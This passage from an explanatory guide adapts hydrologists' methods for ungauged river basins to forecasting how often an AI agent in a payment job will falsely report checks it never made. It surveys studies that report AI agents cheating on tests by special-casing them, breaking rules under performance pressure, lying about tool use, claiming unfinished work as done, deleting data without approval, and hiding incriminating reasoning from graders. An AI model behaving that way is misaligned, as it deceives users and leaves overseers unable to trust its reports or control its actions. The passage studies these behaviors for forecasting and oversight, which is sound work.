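More complicated models did not clearly perform better. The median score was around 0.65 for almost every number of transferred parameters, from three to more than fifteen. Extra parameters can improve the fit to a donor basin's own record, but in the studies that tested this, little or none of the improvement carried over to another basin.

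A descriptor can also mislead when it is a proxy for something else. In France and Australia, predictions got worse with elevation, while in Austria they got better. Parajka and colleagues attribute the difference to dryness, which increases with elevation in France, whereas Austria's high basins are its wet ones. A hydrologist who had learned from Austrian data to trust predictions for mountain basins would have been wrong to do so in France.

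Small studies deserve some suspicion. Similarity, regression and averaging scored above 0.8 only in studies with few basins, and similarity did clearly worse in the large studies. Parajka and colleagues suspect that some researchers with few basins had hand-picked suitable ones. A company with four regimes that it chose itself is in a similar position.

### When similar basins behave differently

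*Spatial proximity, physical similarity, regression and ungaged catchments* (Oudin, Andréassian and colleagues, 2008), the largest single comparison, used 913 French basins and two models. Proximity did best, followed by similarity and then regression. Regression was hardly better than using one median set of parameters for the whole country, so the descriptors added almost nothing. All three methods performed far worse than calibration on local records. Combining proximity with similarity improved results somewhat.

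Proximity's advantage over similarity depends on having enough nearby gauges. Parajka and colleagues report that in the French comparison, the two did about equally well when there were fewer than about 60 gauges per 100,000 square kilometers, or roughly one every 40 kilometers.

The results for regression were even more discouraging in *Catchment variability and parameter estimation in multi-objective regionalisation of a rainfall-runoff model*, a 2010 study of England and Wales. Parameters from its regional relations generally did no better than the model's default values. The researchers suspect that the basins were too varied for one set of relations.

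Similarity can also mislead, because basins that look alike may not behave alike. Oudin, Kay and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Are seemingly physically similar catchments truly hydrologically similar?* For each basin, they drew up one pool of basins that looked similar on the available descriptors and another of basins that behaved similarly, meaning that the model's parameters could be moved between them without much loss. The two pools overlapped significantly for only 60 percent of the basins.

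Oudin and colleagues give two main reasons for the other 40 percent. Many of these basins behave in ways peculiar to them, so no good donor may exist. The descriptors also failed to capture what lies underground. Two valleys with the same slope, rainfall and forest can respond very differently to a storm if only one sits on porous rock. More of the same descriptors would not help, so the researchers call for ones that describe geology by its effect on water.

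Research since then has refined all these methods, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reviewed work from 2000 to 2019 in *Regionalization of hydrological modeling for predicting streamflow in ungauged catchments* and found that the methods could still be much improved in regions with little data. Most AI forecasters also have little data, and some can borrow only from public collections of chats.

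### Which descriptors might predict an agent's behavior

Applying these methods to AI is an inference, and some fit better than others. Similarity, averaging and regression carry over directly, with regimes in place of basins and a behavior rate in place of the parameter. Spatial proximity doesn't, because regimes have no physical locations. The nearest counterpart may be borrowing from the previous version of the same model doing the same job.

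Tools and permissions are obvious descriptors to start with. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations when models worked as plain chatbots, but some in stress tests that combined the authority to act with ambiguous instructions and pressure to perform. The researchers warn that the rates in these tests are higher than in routine use. They also describe the risk as appearing only once certain conditions are met, rather than growing gradually. If so, regimes with real authority may resemble arid basins, where forecasts borrowed from elsewhere do worst, and a long record of harmless chat would be weak evidence of how a model will behave in the payment job.

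The description probably needs more than one row for oversight. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies whether an agent's environment blocks an attempt to use a tool the agent should not use, allows it but issues a strong warning and raises an audit alert, or offers only a mild hint. The experiment also varies the stakes and whether the agent's instructions hold it responsible for violations, with penalties such as an audit or the loss of privileges. A description could record "nobody reviews a change" both for a payment database that rejects a malformed account number and for one that accepts anything, yet an agent may behave differently in them.

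Pressure to reach a target is a less reliable predictor of rule-breaking than it seems. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 tasks in which breaking a rule was the easy way to reach a performance target. In one scenario, a clinical-trial recruiter needs 50 eligible patients but has only 30, and can edit the patient files. Each task came in two versions with the same files and tools. One ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other only made the target attractive. The order raised the violation rate of gpt-oss-120b from 27.5 to 45 percent, but GPT-5.5's rate was 17.5 percent with the order and 25 percent without it. With only 40 tasks per version, the difference for GPT-5.5 may be chance. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that ordering a model to reach a target will make every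 model break more rules.

Two tasks in the same benchmark closely resemble basins that look alike but behave differently. In both, the agent checks whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds and then writes a report, and the possible actions are nearly identical. The models broke the rules in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when it was for renewing a grant from the US National Science Foundation. A forecaster who used one task as the donor for the other would have been wrong by a factor of about 15.

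Li and colleagues suggest that the models may perceive different risks, accountability or expectations in the two roles. They noticed the pair after seeing the results, so the rates for most similar-looking tasks probably differ by less. But the pair shows that a table of tools, permissions and oversight can leave out something that changes the rate many times over.

Training is an AI model's closest equivalent to geology. A model may have learned from millions of examples that grant reports require care, or that a completed checklist earns a reward whether or not anybody did the checks. These lessons affect its behavior everywhere, but an outsider can't infer them from a description of the job, and even the developer knows them only in part. The hydrologists' experience suggests looking for descriptors that capture the causes of behavior. For the payment agent, these might include whether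 graders in its training tasks verified the checks it claimed to have done, and whether anything in the payment job resembles tasks where they didn't.

### How well behavior carries from one context to another

Several recent studies measure the same model tendency in different settings, which gives some idea of how far off a borrowed rate might be. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life in some region, receiving a sum of money or preventing the model's own shutdown. The models made these choices in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a video blog. The researchers used the choices in each context to score how much a model valued each of 50 outcomes.

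The order of the outcomes was almost the same in all five contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Dividing one outcome's score by another's gives an exchange rate, such as how much money a life is worth to the model. These rates were much less stable than the order. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For one pair in ten, it was more than 20 times the lowest, although some of these extreme values probably arise because a ratio becomes unstable when one of the scores is close to zero.

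These choices are hypothetical, and a model's false reports could vary more or less than its stated values. But even with the correlation of 0.96, a forecaster who applied one of these exchange rates from one context to another could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

In a related experiment by Trhlik and colleagues on how Llama-3.3-70B ranks countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, while paraphrasing the prompt did so in only 10 percent. An evaluation that gives the same result under ten wordings may therefore still fail to transfer to a new context. On the 50 outcomes, the bare question gave the second most unusual rankings of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. Many evaluations use bare questions, so they may be worse to borrow from than tests that put the question inside a realistic task.

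How far a tendency carries over to a new regime also depends on the model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured models' willingness to take risks by offering them a choice between a guaranteed payoff and a gamble with even odds. The scenarios varied in the size and kind of payoff, who received it and how realistic the story was. Newer models were generally more consistent, apparently because they calculate which option has the higher average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in nearly every scenario, whatever was at stake. A forecaster who knows that a model chooses this way has good reason to expect the same choices in a new domain.

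Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the leading models because it was more cautious and its caution depended more on the domain. Showing it all the choices together rather than one at a time also changed the amount it considered equal to a 20-token gamble by about 1.5 tokens, while the same change had no effect on three other leading models. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that sensitivity to context may be desirable, since people want an agent to be more careful with their health than with game tokens. But it makes the agent harder to predict in an untested domain. They also say that choices between gambles may not predict riskier conduct by agents, such as breaking safety rules.

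A forecaster can also use evidence from other behaviors of the same model. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviors, including flattery, privacy protection and resistance to manipulation. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviors. A single underlying factor accounted for 60 percent of the variation. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict its performance on untested behaviors.

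That would help more in choosing between two models for the payment job than in forecasting how often either will make a false report. A correlation of 0.54 means that one behavior accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in another. Self-preservation did not follow the pattern, and it correlated negatively with some behaviors. The general score also had a correlation of 0.72 with overall capability, so it may partly measure skill. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviors.

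### How well behavior carries from one version to the next

After a model upgrade, a forecaster often has a full record for the old version and none for the new one. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, tested how useful such a record is. They gave 44 versions from six model families the same 20 small programming tasks under three levels of pressure. In every task, one of five automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, usually by writing a special case for that test. The agents cheated in 64 percent of attempts.

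For the 38 versions with a predecessor in the sample, the researchers compared three forecasts of the cheating rate:

| Forecast | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate of the previous version in the family | 18.3 |
| Average of the other versions in the family | 24.4 |
| Average of all versions | 27.9 |

The closest relative was the best donor, as the nearest gauge often is in France. But its advantage over the family average could be due to chance, and an error of 18 points is large. Some cheating rates changed abruptly from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80 percent of attempts and the next version, Claude Opus 5, in 2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 percent, GPT-6 Sol in 57 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Kimi stayed between 78 and 95 percent through all six of its versions, so its earlier rates would have predicted the later ones well. Ozer and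 colleagues note that newer models may be better at recognizing tests, in which case some of the improvement may not extend to real use.

In their study, differences between versions explained 44 percent of the variation in cheating, while the task and the level of pressure together explained 5 percent. All 20 tasks were short Python exercises in the same kind of sandbox, so the second figure may not contradict the evidence that context matters. In hydrological terms, the researchers compared many rivers under one climate. The result suggests that within a narrow regime, a forecaster should care most about having data on the right version. It is little help in predicting what happens when that version moves from coding to payments.

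Older versions were a better guide in Li and colleagues' comparison of nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 tasks. For seven of the nine, the old violation rate was within a factor of 1.6 of the new one. The largest miss was GPT, whose rate rose from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5, a factor of 3.4. The other exception was Claude Opus, whose rate fell from 1.3 percent to zero, a change that can't be expressed as a factor. Rates fell in five families and rose in four, so the assumption that a newer version is safer would often have been wrong.

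A rate can go out of date even when the version's name stays the same. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that the rate at which model agents gave to a partner they had no information about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under the same model name. The direction of some effects lasted better. Across repeated tests, an unfavorable report about the partner kept reducing giving, and a report about somebody else kept having no effect. The paper therefore lists a model identity and a date with every rate, and the payment company should do the same for its four regimes. If removing the reviewer raised the old version's rate of false reports, the company has some reason to expect a rise in the new version too, but not by the same amount. It should check even the direction, because a stricter order seems to affect different models in different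 directions.

### Choosing a forecast for the payment job

The company can try to improve on its first forecast of 24 false reports per 10,000 tasks, which was the plain geometric mean. Suppose it compares the payment job with each tested regime on three descriptors and scores each difference as 0 for none, 0.5 for some and 1 for large. The distance between the payment job and a regime is the sum of the three scores. These scores, like the rates, are invented.

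| Tested regime | Oversight | Permissions | Task length | Distance | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Customer support | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxed research | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Unattended data cleaning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 |

The simplest use of the distances is to copy the nearest donor, data cleaning, which gives 80. Inverse-distance weighting is a compromise that uses all four donors but lets the closer ones count for more. Each regime's weight is 1 divided by its distance, so the weights are 0.5, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Divided by their sum, 2.5, they become 20, 13, 27 and 40 percent. The company applies these percentages to the logarithms of the rates, for the same reason that it used the geometric mean before:

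0.20 × ln 20 + 0.13 × ln 5 + 0.27 × ln 40 + 0.40 × ln 80 ≈ 3.55

The exponential of 3.55 is about 35, so the forecast is 35 false reports per 10,000 tasks. The three methods give 24, 35 and 80.

One way to choose a method is to test each one on the regimes with known rates. To do this, the company first measures the distances between those regimes by scoring them against each other on the same descriptors. Research is equally close to coding and data cleaning, so the nearest-donor forecast for research is the geometric mean of their rates.

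| Withheld regime | Measured rate | Plain geometric mean | Distance-weighted | Nearest donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding | 20 | 25 (1.3×) | 28 (1.4×) | 40 (2×) |
| Customer support | 5 | 40 (8×) | 34 (6.8×) | 20 (4×) |
| Sandboxed research | 40 | 20 (2×) | 30 (1.3×) | 40 (1×) |
| Unattended data cleaning | 80 | 16 (5×) | 24 (3.3×) | 40 (2×) |

The nearest donor did best overall, and its worst error was 4× instead of 8×. That favors the forecast of 80, but less strongly than it looks from the table, because the company already knew the rates when it wrote down the scores. It could easily have chosen descriptors that made regimes with similar rates look close. Somebody who hasn't seen the rates should do the scoring.

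The rehearsals were also easier than the real task. None of the four tested regimes lets the agent change who gets paid, so they all have the same value in the permissions row, and no rehearsal could show how much permissions matter. Yet that row largely decides the distance-weighted forecast. If the company leaves it out, data cleaning is at distance zero and gets all the weight, so the forecast is 80. If the company counts it double, the four distances become more alike and the forecast falls to about 30. As the row's weight rises further, the forecast approaches the plain mean of 24. The choice among the three numbers therefore depends on how much the company thinks the payment permissions set this job apart from everything it has tested. It should trust the nearest donor if it thinks they matter little, but if it thinks they matter a lot, no donor is close and it has less reason to prefer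 one over another.

In that case, the true rate may also lie outside the range of the donors. A weighted average must fall between 5 and 80, whatever weights the company chooses, but regression can give an estimate outside that range. For example, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four rates against the oversight scores gives about 91 for a job with no oversight. But the line is fitted to only four points, two of which have the same oversight score and rates that differ by a factor of four. Regression also has the worst record of the hydrologists' methods.

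Knowing what causes the false reports would be a better basis for choosing than any of these calculations. Suppose the company reads the false reports from data cleaning and finds that most occurred when a lookup timed out and the agent carried on as if it had worked. The payment job relies on a bank-account lookup that also times out, so the same fault could easily recur, and 80 becomes the most credible forecast. If most of them instead involved damaged spreadsheets, which the payment job doesn't use, data cleaning is a poor donor despite its short distance. Reading 80 logs may take a day or two, and the company could learn more from them than from another descriptor.

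Until somebody has read them, 35 is a reasonable working forecast. It is within a factor of 1.5 of the plain mean and 2.3 of the nearest donor, so the company loses little whichever of the two is right. It should still make sure it could handle 80, because the regime most like the payment job has already produced that many.

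## Replay recorded use through the new model

The forecasts of 24, 35 and 80 false reports all start from rates that the company measured in other jobs. The company could instead collect real requests from users, give them to the agent in a safe copy of its working environment, and count the false reports. When an ungauged river has a rain gauge nearby, hydrologists similarly feed the recorded rain into a model of the basin. The comparison is an inference, and the AI forecaster has an advantage over the hydrologist because she can run the agent itself rather than a model of it.

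Williams and colleagues published the main test of this idea, which they call deployment simulation. They designed it for developers about to put a new model into an existing product. The payment company is instead putting a familiar agent into a new job, so their results only partly apply.

### From old conversations to a checked forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and the candidate model writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 whether a pharmacy opens on Sundays, GPT-5.4 gets the same question after the same earlier messages. It may look up the answer, guess, or guess and claim to have looked it up.

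In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior missing from the researchers' list. The researchers add any it finds, fix the grading instructions for every category, and take the share of flagged replies as the forecast. Unlike a result on trick invoices, this share needs no conversion, because the openings are a random sample of ordinary use. In the fifth step, after release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model. The researchers then check whether they missed any new kinds of misbehavior, whether each known kind rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

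Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of their 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three models before it. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered one set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and a second set on April 20, after improving their software. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so the final forecasts came after the release but could not have been fitted to the results.

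The researchers later found two mistakes that had made the method look better than it was. A programming error had weakened one of the baselines, and the registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The published results include the corrections, so they are no longer a strictly blind test.

### How good the forecasts were

For categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly gave the correct direction in 7 of 13 (54 percent). Across all tracked categories with changes of that size, including misaligned actions such as lying about tools, the replay was right 84 percent of the time.

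There are only thirteen cases, and three of the prompt set's six misses concern extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the set predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. That is fair, since a forecaster learns nothing when every model's failure rate is zero. Without those three cases, though, replay would be right on 9 of 10 and the prompt set on 7 of 10, a gap that chance could easily produce.

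OpenAI reports that the forecast rates had a median error of 1.5×. Across 60 pairs of misbehavior category and model release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude method would produce a high correlation here, because the rates vary so widely. GPT-5.4's most common misbehavior was about 150 times as frequent as its rarest.

One crude method is to assume that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. To compare this with the replay, Williams and colleagues used a score that measures how surprising the real count is under each forecast:

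score = −[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of graded replies, *K* is the number that the grader flagged, and *p* is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The replay beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers' test of whether it forecasts better gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no support at all. Seven of the categories show how the result came about (rates per 100,000 replies):

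| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work as done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

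Lying about tools is the category closest to the payment agent's false reports. In that category, the replay's estimate was almost exact, while the old rate was off by a factor of 3.2. In the score, the replay's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled this gain, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast from replay was that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by only 3.2×. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

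In defense of the replay, they point out that it came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The comparison in the first group favors the replay, because categories are in that group only if the old rate was wrong by at least 1.5×. A forecaster also can't identify that group before the release; she can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the two differ by at least 1.5× in eight categories. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to read the flagged replies, but a weak basis for planning.

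The evidence for the audit is thinner. It has caught only one misaligned behavior, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and did so in hindsight. That behavior was the most frequent in any of these releases, so it was fairly easy to find. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that it can detect behaviors as rare as about 3 per 100,000 replies, assuming it catches every behavior that appears at least ten times. Rarer failures require other statistical methods.

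### Changed conversations and an unfaithful environment

A replay can go wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 had real users, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate)

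GPT-5.4 wrote the replies behind all of these rates. The first factor compares rates that differ only in the conversations, and the second compares rates that differ only in the environment. If the first is 2 and the second is 0.5, they cancel, and the forecast looks perfect although both parts of it are wrong.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, which somewhat surprised the researchers. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to the environment because it depends on how the browser tool works.

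OpenAI regards this as good news, since engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how users will change. But the first factor was small in a setting where that was likely, because one chat model replaced another in the same product within months. It could be much larger when a model is given a new job.

It also matters when the conversations were recorded. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives the model in ChatGPT may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing openings from the most recent weeks, though they did not do so themselves.

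A developer can measure the second factor before the release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this gave a median error for GPT-5.5 of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the gaps for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of those for misaligned behavior.

OpenAI now compares the new model's replay with the old model's replay, so that a bias common to both cancels out. For harassment, the replays gave rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3 percent. Comparing the GPT-5.4 replay with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have predicted a fall of a third. The real rate rose by 13 percent, so comparing the two replays gave the smaller error.

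The same system card describes a setback in the fifth step. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its replay software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. A company that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep a working copy of the software that produced them.

GPT-5.2 labeled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, so the replays were faithful in one important respect. When Williams and colleagues asked the model to sort its own conversations into real use and tests, it labeled 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests. OpenAI reports 5.1 percent for replayed conversations. The rate for conventional evaluations was at least 98.9 percent, often because of obvious cues such as an exam-style question. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter suggests that models grow suspicious when a tool fails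 or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens in real use too. These rates don't measure how such suspicion changes behavior.

### Replaying work that needs tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and rebuilding every file and service those calls use is rarely practical. Running an unreleased model on the live systems instead would risk causing the harm being forecast.

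Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, using only tasks for which they had the complete code. The simulating model could use the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. The original run is useful partly because it records tool failures, such as a service being briefly down, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

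To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real ending of a task and a replayed one, and asked which was real. The replay passed as real in 11.6 percent of comparisons without the extra evidence and 49.5 percent with all of it. A rate of 50 percent would mean the judge could not tell them apart, though the replay could still contain differences the judge overlooked. When OpenAI repeated the test for its next release with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the replay passed as real in only 42 percent of comparisons.

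Whether the rates agree matters more. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own coding tasks, misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, just about within the margin of error. From a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed openings came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the forecast an advantage. In one real incident that closely resembles the payment company's concern, the model stated in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not.

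The latest published replay is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation on more than 54,000 employee coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the graders for misaligned behavior read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that the graders no longer detect. The payment company avoids this problem because its definition of a false report depends on whether a check took place, which the agent's log shows.

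### Public conversations and simulated customers

Few outsiders have a million private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, only a little better than chance.

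Replay is less accurate for the misbehavior that matters most in agents' work than its average result suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. In the six categories they considered most relevant to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work as done, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 percent are only a greeting. Such conversations provide little evidence of how an agent would report on a 30-step task.

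Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as outsiders usually must, reduced accuracy less. The average error for misaligned behavior rose from 3.6× to 4.0×, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found fault with their replies. Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, put the 11 models in both rankings in almost the same order. Both rankings may just reflect general quality, so they could help the payment company choose a model but not forecast its rate of false reports.

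No other developer appears to have published a replication of the OpenAI study. The nearest independent work, from the bank Nubank, simulated customers instead of replaying real conversations. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate both customers asking about their bank cards and the responses of the bank's systems. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a support agent.

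The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, that could be due to chance. A simpler simulation without the researchers' planning software ranked the best version last. The simulated customers also wrote too much. The customer's messages totaled 50 words or fewer in 89 percent of the real conversations, but in only 22 percent of the simulated ones. Bank staff who read a mixture of both recognized 70 percent of the simulated conversations as simulated.

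Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation only to decide which versions to try live, and it may be good enough for that. They also state that it doesn't test how the bank's real systems behave, what persists in them, or the side effects of the agent's actions. In the payment job, a false report does its harm in those untested areas.

### What the payment company can replay

Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning what a model can do or access. Conversations recorded before a tool existed contain no opportunities to use it. Gaining access to the payment database is such a step-change for an agent that has never been able to change an account number.

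The company may still have useful records, because people did the job before the agent. Suppose two employees have been making these changes by hand, and the company kept their emails and logs.

| Part of the job | Record | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' requests | A year of emails to the two employees | Give each one to the agent unchanged |
| Payment database | Nightly backups | Restore the backup from before the request |
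| Bank-account lookup | Logged answers and timeouts | Reuse them, and simulate lookups that nobody made |
| Requests written for an agent | None | Invent some, or wait for real ones |
| Clerks' responses to the agent | None | Simulate them |
| The agent's notes after months on the job | None | None |
| Payments that follow a wrong change | None | None |

Task length is less of an obstacle than it seems. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply, but one reply covers the payment agent's whole task because the agent works through its 30 steps without a human turn.

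Before trusting the replay, the company should test it on tasks where the real rate of false reports is known. In unattended data cleaning, the agent makes 80 false reports per 10,000 tasks. If a replay of those same tasks produces only 50, the simulated environment fails to reproduce more than a third of them, perhaps because its tools never time out. The company should find the cause and fix it. Multiplying every later result by 1.6 to compensate would be riskier, because timeouts may cause a larger or smaller share of the false reports in the payment job.

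Suppose the repaired replay matches data cleaning, and the agent then makes 18 false reports on 3,000 of the archived requests. That is 60 per 10,000, though chance alone would allow a rate from about 36 to 95. This estimate should count for more than the earlier working forecast of 35 because it comes from the agent doing payment tasks with payment tools.

The replay result is still a forecast only for requests that clerks wrote to two experienced colleagues. Those colleagues probably noticed when an account number had a digit missing or a supplier's name looked wrong, and the clerks knew how much they could leave to them. With the agent, the clerks may write less, check less, or send 40 changes in one message. The archive may contain no request like that, and if each change needs its own bank lookup, the agent has 40 chances to report a check it never made.

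## Estimate failures rarer than any seen in testing

Some failures in the payment job would be rarer than false reports and more expensive. For example, if two employees share a name, the agent could enter one's new bank account number in the other's record. Seeing no such mix-up in the 3,000 replayed requests would be only weak reassurance, because even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). At 10,000 tasks a month, that rate would mean an average of ten mix-ups.

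To say more before the launch, the company has to extrapolate from 3,000 requests to the 120,000 it expects in a year, and from customer support to payment records. Statisticians have long had methods for extrapolating to more requests of the same kind, and researchers have recently adapted them to language models, but these methods don't cover a change of use such as the move to payment records.

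### The 100-year flood

A hydrologist often has to estimate the 1-percent flood, also called the 100-year flood, from only 30 years of records. She takes the highest flow of each year and ranks the 30 values. A common convention gives the largest a yearly chance of 1 in 31, the next largest 2 in 31, and so on. She then plots the size of each flood against the logarithm of its chance. If the largest floods lie roughly on a straight line, she extends the line to 1 in 100. Suppose flows above 40 cubic meters per second have a chance of 1 in 3, and flows above 70 a chance of 1 in 30. Each tenfold drop in the chance then adds 30, which puts the 100-year flood at about 86. (These numbers are invented.)

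She has to assume that the basin will keep behaving as it did during those 30 years. The record must also contain the kind of flood that matters most. If snowmelt causes the flood in most years but a hurricane reaches the basin about once in 80 years, the record will probably contain no hurricane. Her line will then describe only snowmelt floods, however carefully she fits it.

### A score for requests that have not failed

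The hydrologist gets a measurement even from a year without a damaging flood, but an AI test usually records only whether the model failed, so 3,000 successes look identical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each success was to a failure. It uses the query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the behavior. For example, a query has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 if the agent would mix up the two employees in 1 of every 10,000 attempts at it.

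Such small probabilities are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

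Jones and colleagues are interested in the riskiest queries. They ask what elicitation probability the top 1 in *n* queries exceed, since that is roughly the highest a deployment of *n* queries will contain. To extend the top values in a straight line, they first convert each *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p* but has no upper or lower limit, so a line can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the flood calculation, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores

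ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds, set the share to 1/*n*:

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The paper has a sign error in the last line, where it prints ln *n* − *b*. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. The formula *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)) converts the score back into a probability.

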